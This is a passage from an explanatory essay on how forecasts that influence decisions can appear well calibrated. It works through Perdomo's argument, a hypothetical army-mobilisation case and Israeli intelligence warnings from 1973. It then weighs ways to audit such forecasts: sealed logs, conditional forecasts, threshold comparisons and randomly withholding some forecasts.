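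Perdomo shows that someone who sees only the resulting data can be badly wrong to conclude that the forecaster had no influence on it and is "just a great predictor." In his example, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is right on average, because the event happens half the time.

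The predictor's forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than that of someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance. If it always forecast 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Perdomo therefore argues that a good predictor should also steer events. But lower error is a poor reason to steer, because in Case B minimising error would mean choosing a forecast that leads to war.

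In Case A, where mobilising at 25% deters the rival, a predictor can pass a calibration check in the same way. Over 100 crises, for example, it could choose at random whether to forecast just below or just above 25%, doing each half the time.

| Forecast | Crises | Army | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 25% | 50 | Stays in barracks | 20 (40%) |
| Just above 25% | 50 | Mobilises | 5 (10%) |
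| All | 100 | | 25 (25%) |

An auditor who rounds the forecasts to whole percentages will find 100 forecasts of 25% and 25 attacks. The predictor seems perfectly calibrated, although the true risk was not 25% in any of the crises. If it had always forecast just above 25%, the army would have mobilised every time and there would have been about 10 attacks instead of 25. But its record would look worse, because it would seem to have exaggerated the danger.

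Testing other predictors on the old records doesn't help. A predictor that always forecast just above 25% would score no better on these 100 crises, because the auditor can only compare its forecasts with the 25 attacks that took place. Perdomo proves more generally that if a predictor passes the right calibration tests, none of the alternatives can outscore it on the data it produced, even if one of them would have produced better data.

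But the auditor could discover the influence by comparing forecasts just below 25% with those just above. The proof in Perdomo's example covers only tests that respond smoothly to the forecast, and this comparison changes abruptly at the threshold.

### What outsiders can't compare

All these checks require knowing what the forecast was, what the operator did, and what happened in each case. Anyone can record a public forecast and compare it with what happens later. But if the forecast is secret, outsiders usually learn only what happened, and sometimes what the operator did.

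An operator who mobilises on a secret forecast can claim success whatever happens. If no attack comes, he can say he prevented it, and if one does, he can say he saw it coming. He can also choose which forecasts to release. A forecaster who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about ten right. If the operator releases only the correct answers, outsiders will see a perfect record.

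The operator may not be able to check the forecasts properly either. The Agranat Commission found that only one body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the prime minister and cabinet had no second estimate to compare with Zeira's. Historians had to wait much longer, and the article that disputes the usual account of the May 1973 alert appeared 40 years later.

Secrecy makes it easier to trace how a forecast affected decisions. An insider with complete records has only one reader to follow, whereas a public forecast may affect thousands of people who keep no records.

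### Logs and recorded conditions

The simplest safeguard is a dated log that records each forecast before the event, along with the operator's decision and his reasons. The operator can deposit a sealed copy with a court to stop anyone from rewriting the log. The log has to include the forecasts that led to no action, so that an auditor can compare them with the forecasts that did.

A clear record from May 1973 might have shown whether the army called up reservists because of the warning or because of the parade. It could not have shown what Egypt would have done without the call-up. Officials also have reasons to leave things out of a log that might embarrass them, and a full list of secret forecasts would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

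The forecaster can also record a conditional forecast in advance. If an adviser writes "40% chance of attack if we don't mobilise, 10% if we do", the absence of an attack doesn't prove that he exaggerated. Over many cases, an auditor can check the forecasts for the actions the operator took, but not for the ones the operator rejected.

One half of such a forecast, the chance of war without a peace initiative, survives from 1973. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* reports that in May Roger Merrick, a relatively junior analyst at the US State Department, put the chance of war between Israel and Egypt within six months above 50% unless there was a credible American initiative. War came in October. If another analyst had put the same chance at 10%, the outcome would favour Merrick's figure by at least five to one. But one case is weak evidence of skill, and it can't show whether a peace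 initiative would have prevented the war.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

If the operator acts whenever a forecast crosses a fixed threshold, an auditor can compare cases on either side of it, as researchers did with Wisconsin's risk labels. This is the easiest method to defend ethically, because it doesn't change how the operator treats any case.

It requires many similar cases, however. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Case A's attack rates of 40% and 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. She needs about 32 crises on each side of the threshold. If a government faces one such crisis every two years, collecting them would take 128 years.

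The crises on either side of the threshold also have to be alike. They were alike in the example of 100 crises because the predictor chose the side at random. But a predictor rewarded for accuracy would put every forecast in Case A at exactly 25%, leaving none just below for comparison. An analyst who wants the army to mobilise can also spoil the comparison by rounding up his more alarming cases. An unusual number of forecasts at or just above the threshold is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since people also like round numbers.

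### Withholding some forecasts at random

The most direct way to tell an averted event from a mistaken forecast is to log every forecast but withhold a random share from the operator. Suppose a predictor forecasts a 40% risk of attack in each of many crises, and the army mobilises only when the cabinet sees the forecast.

| What is true | Attacks when the cabinet sees the forecast | Attacks when it doesn't |
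|---|---|---|
| The warning is right and mobilising deters | 10% | 40% |
| The warning is a false alarm | 10% | 10% |
| Mobilising provokes the rival | 95% | 10% |

The first two rows are identical when the cabinet sees the forecast, so nobody can tell an averted attack from a false alarm by looking at an ordinary record. The rows differ when the forecast is withheld, so those cases show whether it was accurate when nobody acted on it. The difference between the columns is the effect of showing the forecast.

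This still doesn't measure the effect of giving one forecast instead of another. To measure that, someone would have to show the cabinet different numbers at random, much as the Oak School experimenters gave teachers random names. Doing this with warnings of war would be indefensible. A milder version would randomly raise or lower only the forecasts within a point of the threshold. This would mislead the cabinet very little, and by its own rule the cabinet should hardly care which way those decisions go. But if the rule is mistaken, as it is in Case A, the random choice can still make a large difference to the risk of attack.

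Withholding warnings is also dangerous. In Case A, withholding 32 warnings would lead to about ten more attacks than showing the cabinet all of them. Doctors accept randomized trials provided that they don't know which treatment is better, patients consent, and an independent committee can stop the trial early. But citizens can't consent to an experiment with forecasts they don't know about. Withholding forecasts at random is easier to justify where help is scarce anyway, as when tutoring places are assigned by lottery.

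A government might test the predictor only on minor questions, such as next month's grain imports. This could show whether officials follow the predictor's advice and whether its forecasts on those questions are accurate. The results would be poor evidence about war, because officials behave differently then and the predictor might too.

For rare events, even a government willing to take the risk would have too few cases. Suppose a predictor's influence doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an experimenter would need about 2,300 years with the forecasts and another 2,300 without them. The cases may also not be independent. If Israeli officers discounted the next warning because May 1973 had been quiet, then the spring alert changed the result in October, and the two are not separate trials.

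In such cases the best evidence may come from the other side. In November 1972, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira told ministers that the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal was "close to zero". No attack came, so he seemed to be right, but Israel then received news that Sadat had put his plan aside for the moment, so the warning may have been right too.

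The 2013 article uses Egyptian memoirs in a similar way to argue that Egypt was not about to attack in May. Memoirs are weaker evidence than orders because memoirists know how events turned out and may want to appear to have planned them. Egyptian documents from that spring would be more useful, especially if they recorded what Sadat had decided before the Israeli alert and, if he changed his mind, why.
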